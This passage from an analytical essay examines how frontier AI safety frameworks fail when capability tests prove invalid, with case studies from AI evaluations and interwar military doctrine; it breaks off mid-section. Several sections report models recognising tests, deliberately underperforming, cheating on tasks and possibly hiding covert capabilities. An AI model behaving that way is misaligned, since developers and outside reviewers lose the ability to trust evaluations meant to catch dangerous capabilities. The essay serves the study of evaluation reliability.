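# How frontier safety frameworks should be revised when their evaluations prove invalid

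## What is a frontier safety framework, and what depends on its tests?

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which abilities would make one of its models dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if a model turns out to have them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those that power ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. The frameworks address large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons, attacks on computer systems, or AI research that runs faster than people can supervise. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies that have since followed.

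Developers write these policies before the dangers arise. Anthropic (2026) describes its own as an attempt to deal with risks that do not exist at the time of writing but could emerge quickly. It chose to make conditional, or "if-then", commitments, under which the company applies stricter safeguards if a model can do a specified dangerous thing. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a capable model, such as a filter on dangerous requests or better protection against theft. A company can make such a promise years early and pay for the safeguards only once the condition is met. To find out when it is met, developers rely on capability evaluations, which are structured tests of whether a model can do something dangerous.

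Some of a framework's tests will turn out to be unreliable. The developer can then change the test, the level of ability it treats as dangerous, or what it has promised to do when a model reaches that level. Each change needs a different justification, though they can look much the same from outside the company.

### A biological-weapons threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets one of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the High level if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could have done with the tools of 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found does not count. OpenAI requires security controls for a model at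 this level, and safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company gets access. A model reaches the higher level, Critical, if it could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. OpenAI promises to halt further development at that level until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, describes three common ways a frontier developer could find out whether a model had reached High. The simplest is to compare the new model's scores on standard biology benchmarks with those of an older model that the developer already judged safe to release. If the new model does consistently worse, the developer can stop there. A "bottleneck" assessment checks whether the model can supply the skill that experts think keeps novices from making a weapon, such as laboratory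 technique. A threat simulation has novices attempt a simulated version of the core steps of an attack, with and without the model, and measures how much the model raises their success rate. Automated tests are quick but often give an incomplete picture. Studies with human participants take much longer, but their results apply better to the real world.

All of these tests are indirect, because no company can stage a real attack to see whether its model helps. Somebody therefore has to argue from a score to a conclusion about danger. Validity is the degree to which a test supports the conclusion that people draw from its result, so the same test can be valid for one purpose and nearly useless for another.

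If a model does badly on a written biology quiz even after testers have tried hard to draw out its full ability (called elicitation), it probably cannot coach a novice through making a pathogen. The low score supports a rule-out argument, a case that the model is still clearly below the threshold. A high score is much weaker evidence that the model has crossed the threshold, because making a weapon also takes equipment, materials and hands-on skill. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to argue that it was high either.

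### Test, threshold and commitment

The biological example has three layers. The test produces evidence about what a model can do. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger measures. The commitment is what the developer says it will do when a model crosses the threshold. A developer can revise any one of these without changing the others, and different evidence bears on each.

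| Layer | In the biological example | What would be a reason to revise it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Novices attempt simulated steps of an attack, with and without the model | Scores do not track what people can really do with the model |
| Threshold | Meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat | Serious harm turns out to begin at a lower or higher level of ability |
| Commitment | Security controls, and misuse safeguards before outside release | Attackers get round the safeguards, or other measures protect better |

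Suppose OpenAI runs a trial with novices, and the testers, short of time, give them a version of the model that refuses half their questions. The participants do no better than people working without the model, even though it is well past the High threshold. OpenAI's definition of High and its promise about safeguards are still sensible, but the company wrongly concludes from the trial that the model is below High and releases it without the safeguards. This doesn't break its promise, and an auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had followed its own procedure would find nothing wrong.

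A test can also overstate danger, leading the company to apply safeguards it does not need. This is usually the less serious mistake, though repeated false alarms give employees a reason to stop taking the rule seriously. Other tests are inconclusive. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to resolve its doubts about biological risks, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time the trial finished. The company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but concedes that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies or governments to do the same.

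A bad test does more damage when a developer has tied the layers of its framework closely together. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and first proposed policies of this kind, compared the existing ones in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmark scores, unlike most of the others. When a threshold is set as a benchmark score, the test and the threshold are almost the same thing, so an invalid benchmark makes the threshold invalid too. Microsoft preferred qualitative thresholds because they leave room to adjust while the science is young.

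Anthropic now largely leaves open which tests it will use. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and it builds its recommendations around strong arguments for safety instead. This lets Anthropic replace a broken test without amending the policy. It also makes the policy harder to check, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

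Outside critics tend to want quantitative thresholds. The expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, want Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. A number makes it easier to hold a company to its promise, but if the test behind that number stops being valid, the company is still committed to using it.

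Under its framework, OpenAI fully tracks a dangerous capability only if the risk meets five criteria, one of which is that OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely follow the potential for harm. Taken literally, this means that a category whose tests had all proved invalid would no longer qualify and would move to a list of research topics with looser duties. OpenAI seems unlikely to do this with biology, but the wording allows it. The framework deals better with one particular failure, when a model underperforms on tests relative to real use. OpenAI will then either find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or work from a deliberately high estimate of what the model can do, so safeguards can still be triggered when the test is invalid.

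### Who has a framework, and which laws require one

METR's December 2025 list includes twelve companies with frontier safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The number had more than doubled within the year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The frameworks differ in content. METR found that nine of the twelve include capability thresholds, and only seven state an intention to draw out a model's full ability during testing.

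Some AI companies, most of them Chinese, have not published a full framework. As of June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai, and it urged the French company Mistral to publish a full one. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had both pledged at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to write such a policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index of these documents, listed both among the signatories that had not yet done so.

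Companies that have frontier safety frameworks use them and revise them. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and that this classification required stronger safeguards. A few weeks earlier, the company had said it would revise its framework.

Governments have started to build on the same structure. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers how they define and assess their capability thresholds. Most of the duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) credits the California law with inspiring similar ones in New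 York and Illinois. In the European Union, developers that sign the Code of Practice under the AI Act agree to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

These laws make a bad test more consequential. A Californian developer that has written a worthless test into its framework is now legally required to keep following the framework until it changes the text. However, a developer's voluntary policy and its legally binding one can be separate documents. Anthropic meets its statutory duties through a separate compliance framework, so amending its better-known policy does not automatically change its legal obligations.

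### Rules that freeze and rules that drift

METR found that all twelve frameworks include provisions for updating, but it is hard to tell which changes are warranted.

Ossification occurs when a rule stays in force after its basis has failed, because changing it is too hard. For example, a developer might know that its biology quiz no longer provides useful evidence about danger but keep using it, because an amendment would require board approval and explanations to regulators, and would bring a week of bad press. This can happen even if nobody believes in the rule, as long as each person who could change it would rather not be the one to start.

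Goalpost-shifting is changing a standard because its result is unwelcome, without independent reason to think the standard wrong. Suppose a model crosses the biological threshold shortly before its launch, and the safeguards would take three months to build. The company then concludes that the test was too easy. That may well be true, but this is still goalpost-shifting, because nobody would have looked for the flaw if the result had been convenient. An outsider can't tell this from an honest correction, since in both cases the company discards a test that went against it.

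In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Those pledges belong to the commitment layer, so a failed test would not by itself have been a reason to change them. Some of the companies cited their competitors' behaviour as the reason.

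### Why armed forces are a useful comparison

Frontier safety frameworks are only about three years old, so they offer little evidence of how institutions treat rules whose basis has failed. Armed forces have a far longer record. Doctrine is an armed force's official account of how it should fight, and it shapes what officers learn, what units practise and which weapons the force buys. Armies write doctrine largely in peacetime and check it with exercises, war games and weapons trials. Like a trial in which novices rehearse a simulated attack, these checks stand in for an event that nobody can stage. Their validity seldom becomes clear until a war begins and mistakes kill people. Some armies have then kept a doctrine that was plainly failing, while others have replaced theirs, though not always with a better one. Scholars have spent decades trying to explain the difference. Applying their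 work to AI is an argument by analogy and draws no support from the AI policies themselves. The analogy is also limited, because an army at war finds out fairly quickly that something is wrong, even if it misreads the cause, whereas a developer that released a dangerous model because of a bad test might not find out for years.

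## How do capability tests fail, and how is the failure found?

Developers discover some faulty tests well before anyone gets hurt, usually because two pieces of evidence disagree. For example, a new model is plainly better than the old one in daily use but scores the same, or an outside reviewer draws a different conclusion from the same data. Wrongly clearing a model is usually a more serious error than raising a false alarm.

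### Saturation

A test saturates when models score so high on it that it no longer registers improvement. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that a really good model and an extremely good one will both score 100%, so nobody can tell them apart. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the history of MMLU, a general-knowledge quiz that developers once cited routinely. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and the differences between them could be noise.

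A saturated test can mislead a developer that judges a new model's safety by comparing its score with an older model's. If both score 91% and the older one has caused no harm, the two look equally safe, even if the new one is far more capable. Saturation is easier to notice when the developer needs a low score to rule out a dangerous capability, because it can see that the score is high. A test is probably saturated if successive models all score near the top while they keep improving on harder tests or in ordinary use.

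By February 2026, most of Anthropic's tests of whether a model could work autonomously had saturated. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives several reasons to distrust the answers. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest extra tooling. The least worrying answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. Five of the 16 at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic went back to only those five and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, though one of them had never directly answered the question.

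All of these flaws make a "safe" result more likely. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because it had its own test results and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

By August, Benzinga (2026) reported, Anthropic had become less confident in its judgement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. METR then examined a private version of the same risk report, along with other internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

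A harder test is the obvious remedy, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that each generation of tests costs more to create than the last. Many academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had cost on the order of $100,000.

### Statistical error

A test can also produce a result too imprecise to act on. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete half the time. To find it, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve of the model's chance of success against the human time, and takes the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

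For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, this gave about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains why the range is so wide. METR, where Cotra works, has few very long tasks and has had to estimate how long many of them take humans. Opus 4.6 also solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little data to constrain the upper end of the curve. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to around eight or 20 hours.

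Suppose a framework called for stronger safeguards once a model could handle a full working week, or 40 hours. The central estimate for Opus 4.6 is well below 40 hours, but the interval extends far above it, so the result would not show whether the model had crossed the threshold. This kind of error can go either way, but here there is more room for the model to be better than estimated, since the top of the interval is more than five times the estimate and the bottom is a little under half of it.

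In May 2026, METR noted on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays people at least $50 an hour to attempt them, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to attempt one.

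Re-analysis by outsiders suggests that even the published intervals are too narrow. METR treats the human time for each task as known exactly, though it may come from a handful of attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for that uncertainty, and the intervals grew 14% wider. Counting the human attempts that failed raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double changed much less, by under 10% in every variation. However, METR's switch to a new task set in January had cut its estimate of the recent doubling time from 109 days to 89 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

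The scale itself is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with human time. Between about two and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A developer that wrote a threshold in hours could badly misjudge how much warning it would get.

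In November 2026, METR published new measurements that included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. One of the open-ended tasks was to design a new test for AI models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, though they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Experts have to read a research design to judge it, and they may disagree, whereas a computer can check whether a program runs. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

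### Poor match with the real threat

A precise score is of little use if the test differs too much from the danger it is meant to measure. METR calculates its time horizon from self-contained tasks with clear goals and automatic scoring. It acknowledges that most jobs are messier, and found that its agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result.

The gap between benchmark results and performance on real work may be very large. In November 2026 OpenAI and Google released figures on how well their models handled real work inside the companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these figures with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These multiples are rough, because they compare an extrapolation with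 work that often depends on knowing a company's own code and history. But a gap of that size suggests that benchmarks make models look more capable of research, and so more dangerous, than they are in practice.

A mismatch can also make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic surveyed its staff on whether Opus 4.6 could fully replace a junior researcher. METR objected that this bar was too high, because research could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. A model could therefore fall short of the bar and still cause the harm the test was meant to warn of.

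Finding a mismatch of either kind requires studying what people do with the models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that current benchmarks cover mainly software engineering and leave out work such as choosing which research ideas to pursue. It proposes that companies track how researchers spend their time, what share of the research budget goes to computing instead of people, and how many AI errors get past human review. These measures are all imperfect, but their weaknesses differ, so a developer could notice when one moved and the others did not.

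### The biology laboratory trial

Biology has had the most thorough check of this kind. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* recounts that in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra protections after they could neither prove that the models posed a biological risk nor rule it out. Models were already beating experts on written questions about laboratory work, but nobody knew whether they could help a beginner do that work in practice.

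*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial on this question. This is probably the long trial that Anthropic found ambiguous. Anthropic didn't name the trial, but it made its statement six days after these results came out, and the Frontier Model Forum, of which Anthropic is a member, helped fund the work.

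The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. After a preliminary exercise in handling small volumes of liquid, they had to grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a virus of a kind used in gene therapy and take a final measurement. They received training only in safety and how to use AI. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each had come from.

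Only four of the 77 participants with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. It also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

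So the benchmarks had exaggerated the danger, at least for beginners using the models of mid-2025. But the trial could also have missed a real and worrying effect. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Far fewer did, which left only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The conditions also differed from those of a real attack. Participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, which would make them less successful than a determined attacker. But they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the steps into a single process. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

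Experts don't agree on how much help to a novice counts as meaningful, so even a developer that knew the multiplier was exactly 1.4 couldn't say whether the model had reached OpenAI's High level. A larger trial would not solve this, because the threshold itself is vague.

Most of the trial's data also concerns models older than OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which were both released in early August 2025, while the trial was running. It had begun on 26 June, and participants got GPT-5 on 7 August and Opus 4.1 only on 18 August, four days before the last session. The researchers published the results in February 2026, the month in which Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Lee puts the horizon of Opus 4.6 on METR's software tasks at four times that of GPT-5. That is not a measure of biological skill, but it gives a sense of how much the models had improved while the researchers were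 analysing their samples.

### Weak elicitation

If testers do too little to draw out a model's full ability, the model looks safer than it is. A score shows what a model did on one occasion with one set of tools and instructions, and someone more skilled may later get the model to do more.

The laboratory trial may have suffered from this. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, although much of the work involved judging things by eye. The models also gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that a beginner could not easily spot. The researchers had arranged for the models to run without safety filters, so filters were not the explanation. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so getting participants to use AI more would probably not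 have been enough. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues leave open how much of the gap is due to unskilled users and how much to benchmarks that overstate the models' abilities.

Evaluators can expose weak elicitation by trying harder to draw out the model's abilities and seeing whether the score goes up. Before running the main test, METR works with a new model on a small set of practice tasks, where it chooses suitable software tools and fixes spurious failures. Afterwards it checks whether the model ran out of its allowance of text, since it might have succeeded with more. The Frontier Model Forum also advises developers to check whether a model scored low because it refused to answer or deliberately underperformed.

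METR's reviewers also look for cheating, where a model scores points without doing the task. Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, as does training data that contains the test's answers. A single test can therefore have some errors that overstate capability and others that understate it, and they won't necessarily cancel out.

All this takes time that testers often lack. A time-horizon measurement usually takes METR at least one or two weeks. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it had ten working days of access and ran only a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Having so many scores does little to protect against weak elicitation if the same people produced all of them in the same way.

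### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell, at least sometimes, that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It mainly threatens tests of how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it would sabotage its developer's work, because good behavior in a test the model recognizes is poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. It could also affect capability tests if a model deliberately underperformed, and in both cases the model would look safer than it is.

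METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's assessment of the model's behaviour had been. METR thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more to find. These misses don't prove that the model had recognised the tests, because an ordinary gap in coverage could also have caused them.

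Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes and that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it thinks. Rerunning the same test would not resolve this, because a model that recognised the test once could do so again. Comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary work gives better evidence.

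METR did have some evidence of that sort, because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model was very low, but it would have been less confident without that evidence. It had also relied on public use when it reviewed the staff survey. Such evidence is reasonable for judging a model that is already public, but it can't help a company decide whether to release one. A framework's tests are meant to show whether a model is dangerous before it is released.

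### What outside reviewers get to see

People outside the company found many of these faults, but what they could find depended on what the company showed them. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it did not redact anything. Reviewers who see only a report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't discover that a test was badly run if the report leaves that out.

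METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses extensive internal data to assess how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusion. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

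### What a clearance from a bad test is worth

A worked example shows roughly how much is at stake when a test is invalid. Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that its new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The developer's test flags 90% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of safe ones (its specificity), and the new model passes.

The developer starts with a 10% estimate that the model is dangerous, so of 1,000 models like it, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. The test would clear 10 of the dangerous ones and 810 of the safe ones. Of the 820 that pass, 10 would be dangerous, or about 1.2%. A pass therefore cuts the developer's estimate of the risk by a factor of about eight.

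Now suppose the testers elicited the model badly, so the test actually flags only 30% of dangerous models. It still clears 810 safe models, but it also clears 70 dangerous ones, so about 8% of the 880 that pass are dangerous. The developer believes the risk is 1.2% when it should believe 8%, which is only slightly lower than its estimate before testing.

A test can also fail by raising too many false alarms. If it catches 90% of dangerous models but clears only half of the safe ones, a pass is still fairly reassuring, but an alarm is much weaker evidence of danger.

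| How the test really performs | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of dangerous models, clears 90% of safe ones | 1.2% | 50% |
| Catches 30% of dangerous models, clears 90% of safe ones | 8.0% | 25% |
| Catches 90% of dangerous models, clears 50% of safe ones | 2.2% | 17% |

The numbers are invented, but a sensitivity of 30% is plausible. The biology trial, one of the most careful tests anyone had run, had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

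A developer will rarely know for certain that its test has failed. If it thinks the true sensitivity is equally likely to be 90% or 30%, a pass leaves the risk at about 4.7%, nearly four times what it would be if the test were sound. Serious doubt about a test should therefore change the decision even before a failure is confirmed, but it should not make the developer think the model is more dangerous than it did before testing.

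Running the same test again doesn't help much either. Two passes on independent tests, each as good as the developer believed, would reduce the risk to about 0.14%. But if the test misses a dangerous model because nobody has found the right way to use the model, a second run will probably miss it for the same reason, and the risk stays near 8%. To reduce it, the developer needs a test that would fail for different reasons.

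## Why do militaries keep doctrine that has failed?

Officers sometimes have a good reason to keep a poor doctrine. When orders arrive late and nobody is sure where the enemy is, thousands of soldiers can act together only if they have all learned the same way of fighting. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation* argues that an army about to go to war may prefer a poor doctrine that everyone accepts to none at all, even if someone could prove at the last minute that it was not quite right.

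That explains why an army would not rewrite its manuals the week before an invasion, but not why armies have kept a doctrine through ten years of peace, or through months of a war in which it was plainly not working. Political scientists have looked for the cause in what officers want, what they believe and which statistics they watch. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions about when an army will change its doctrine.

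### Organisational interest

Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), a study of France, Britain and Germany between the world wars, treats an army as a large organisation that tries to reduce uncertainty. Fixed procedures let commanders predict what their own units will do. Changing doctrine makes those units unpredictable, at least for a while, which gives officers a reason to resist any new doctrine.

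Militaries can usually resist reform in peacetime because nobody can prove much about how well a doctrine works. According to the MIT notes, even an exercise with a full corps of two or three divisions costs so much that armies almost never hold one. Reformers therefore have to rely on argument to persuade officers who rose by mastering the existing methods. Officers also have only one possible employer, whereas doctors can change clients and some can change countries. This gives officers a strong reason to settle problems in private, since a public quarrel would give outsiders an opportunity to intervene.

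Posen and another political scientist, Jack Snyder, also predicted that armies left to themselves will prefer to attack. Offensive operations are more complicated, which justifies a larger budget. Quick, decisive victories bring prestige. An attacker can also carry out its own plan instead of reacting to the enemy's.

Snyder's main case is 1914. In *The Ideology of the Offensive*, he tries to explain why the European powers all adopted offensive strategies despite considerable evidence that the defender had the advantage. The evidence was recent, and officers had access to it. Knowledge Should Be Free's *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* (2021), a set of reading notes on one of Snyder's articles, mentions the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War, in which entrenched troops with accurate weapons had a huge advantage over their attackers. Van Evera (1984)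 likewise writes that Europeans failed to learn defensive lessons from the wars fought between 1860 and 1914.

Posen and Snyder disagree about the role of civilian leaders. Posen expects them to step in as foreign threats grow and push the army towards a doctrine that suits the country's needs. Snyder puts more weight on what happens when they stay out and the army follows its own preferences. Both, though, see the army as the source of the error and civilians as the people most likely to correct it.

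### French doctrine between the wars

France is a hard case for both of them. In 1940 the French army had a strongly defensive doctrine, and Germany defeated it in about six weeks. In a chapter of Katzenstein's *The Culture of National Security* (1996) and in her book *Imagining War*, Elizabeth Kier asks why an army that supposedly prefers to attack committed itself so firmly to defence.

Kier shows that French officers in the 1920s had not concluded from the First World War that attacks were futile. The usual explanation for France's defensive doctrine is that the slaughter, particularly at Verdun, had taught them this. In fact they argued about fortifications for almost a decade. Marshal Pétain wanted a continuous line to keep the Germans out. Ferdinand Foch, who had commanded the Allied armies in 1918, thought a "Wall of China" would commit France to defeat, and he and several other generals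 wanted forts mainly as bases from which to attack. Meanwhile, the official war plans called for an advance into Germany that would cut the country in two. The plans became openly defensive only in 1929, and Kier thinks officers then began to cite the war's defensive lessons to support a choice they had made for other reasons.

Posen attributes France's choice of a defensive doctrine to the balance of power. France was too weak to beat Germany alone and needed British help, and a defensive doctrine would stop the British from seeing France as the aggressor. Kier objects that the timing doesn't fit. France had worried about German power and sought British support throughout the 1920s, while its plans were still offensive, and it changed them before Hitler took power and before German rearmament began. She also finds no evidence that either government cared how French doctrine looked from London.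 French planners meant to draw the German army into Belgium so that it would threaten Britain, which fits poorly with the idea that they were seeking British approval.

France's weakness relative to Germany could justify either an offensive or a defensive doctrine. In the early 1920s an official report argued that France had to attack, because Germany's larger population and industry would win a long war. A decade later the strategic facts had changed relatively little, but the accepted view was that France had to defend, because it could win only a long war in which allies had time to help.

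Kier's own explanation has two steps, the first of which is a political decision. The French Left feared that a professional army would obey its generals against the republic, while the Right feared that an army of briefly trained citizens would not put down a revolution. Neither side was thinking mainly about Germany. In 1928 the Left and its allies won and cut military service to one year.

The second step is how the army interpreted that decision. Kier defines an organisation's culture as the shared assumptions, values and beliefs that affect what its members notice and how they interpret it. French officers believed that only soldiers with years of service could attack, so when parliament left them with one-year conscripts, they concluded that the army could only defend. Nobody ordered them to reach that conclusion, they had money for tanks, and they knew what German officers were writing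 about armoured warfare.

The generals probably did believe that one-year soldiers were useless, although they had opposed the one-year law and so had a motive to say it. Kier points to an episode from before the First World War, when the belief did the army serious damage. French intelligence had reported that Germany would put its reservists in the front line. French commanders did not believe that reservists could take part in an offensive, so they dismissed the reports and underestimated the German attack by twenty corps, or at least 680,000 men. They had no motive to pretend in this case, since an army has nothing to gain by misjudging its enemy on that scale.

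The episode also gives reason to doubt that better evidence will correct a bad doctrine. By 1928 French officers had seen the Germans use reservists successfully in the opening battles of 1914, and France had lost a war in 1870 to a larger army built on universal service. The officers still believed that such soldiers could not attack.

Charles de Gaulle, then a little-known officer, tried to change the doctrine in the 1930s. He proposed seven armoured divisions manned by 100,000 soldiers serving six years each. As Kier points out, he shared his superiors' belief that short-service troops could not do the job, so he tied his new doctrine to a professional army that the Left would never accept. In 1936 he scandalised his fellow officers by seeking help from Paul Reynaud, a member of parliament, and the following year the high command dropped him from the promotion list.

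Kier takes this as evidence that civilian intervention can make an army less willing to change. The evidence is suggestive, but Reynaud was one politician lobbying from outside the government. A war minister who gave the army a direct order might have had more success, but no French minister tried.

The budget is a better test of Posen and Snyder's claim that armies seek more resources. In 1936 the French chief of the general staff, Maurice Gamelin, asked for nine billion francs, and the left-wing government gave him fourteen billion. The British services also often asked for less than civilians thought they needed. Posen's account of civilians fits this evidence better, because French politicians did respond to the growing danger from Germany, but they did so by giving the army more money and letting it decide how to fight.

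Kier therefore has the stronger case on the dates. Her theory is harder to test elsewhere, since a scholar who knows what doctrine an army chose can easily find a belief to match. To guard against this, Kier establishes the army's culture from independent material such as academy courses, training manuals and military journals. She also accepts that culture alone did not change French doctrine, because the army kept its offensive plans until politicians shortened military service.

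Some historians doubt that French doctrine was to blame. Porch (2000) argues in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940* that the doctrines of France and Britain were sound enough and that their armies failed to carry them out effectively. In *France in the Age of Total War* (2022), Porch describes French planners struggling to agree on a coherent scheme amid political division and rivalry between and within the armed services. One defeat cannot show which explanation is right, because either a bad doctrine or poor execution of a decent one can lose a campaign in six weeks. Kier could be right about why France chose its doctrine even if Porch is right about why France lost.

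### Watching the wrong figure

An army may also keep a failing doctrine because the figures it watches look acceptable. *Winning the Next War* (Rosen, 1994) argues that armed forces can adapt and do not always prepare to fight the last war. What they learn in wartime, however, depends on their measure of effectiveness, the quantity they use to judge whether their approach is working. If a navy judges its anti-submarine patrols by the miles they cover, its captains will get better at covering miles as they gain experience, whether or not fewer merchant ships sink. Somebody has to choose a new measure before they can learn anything useful from the fighting.

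Gartner (1997), in *Strategic Assessment in War*, turned this idea into a model that predicts when a strategy will change. It works as follows:

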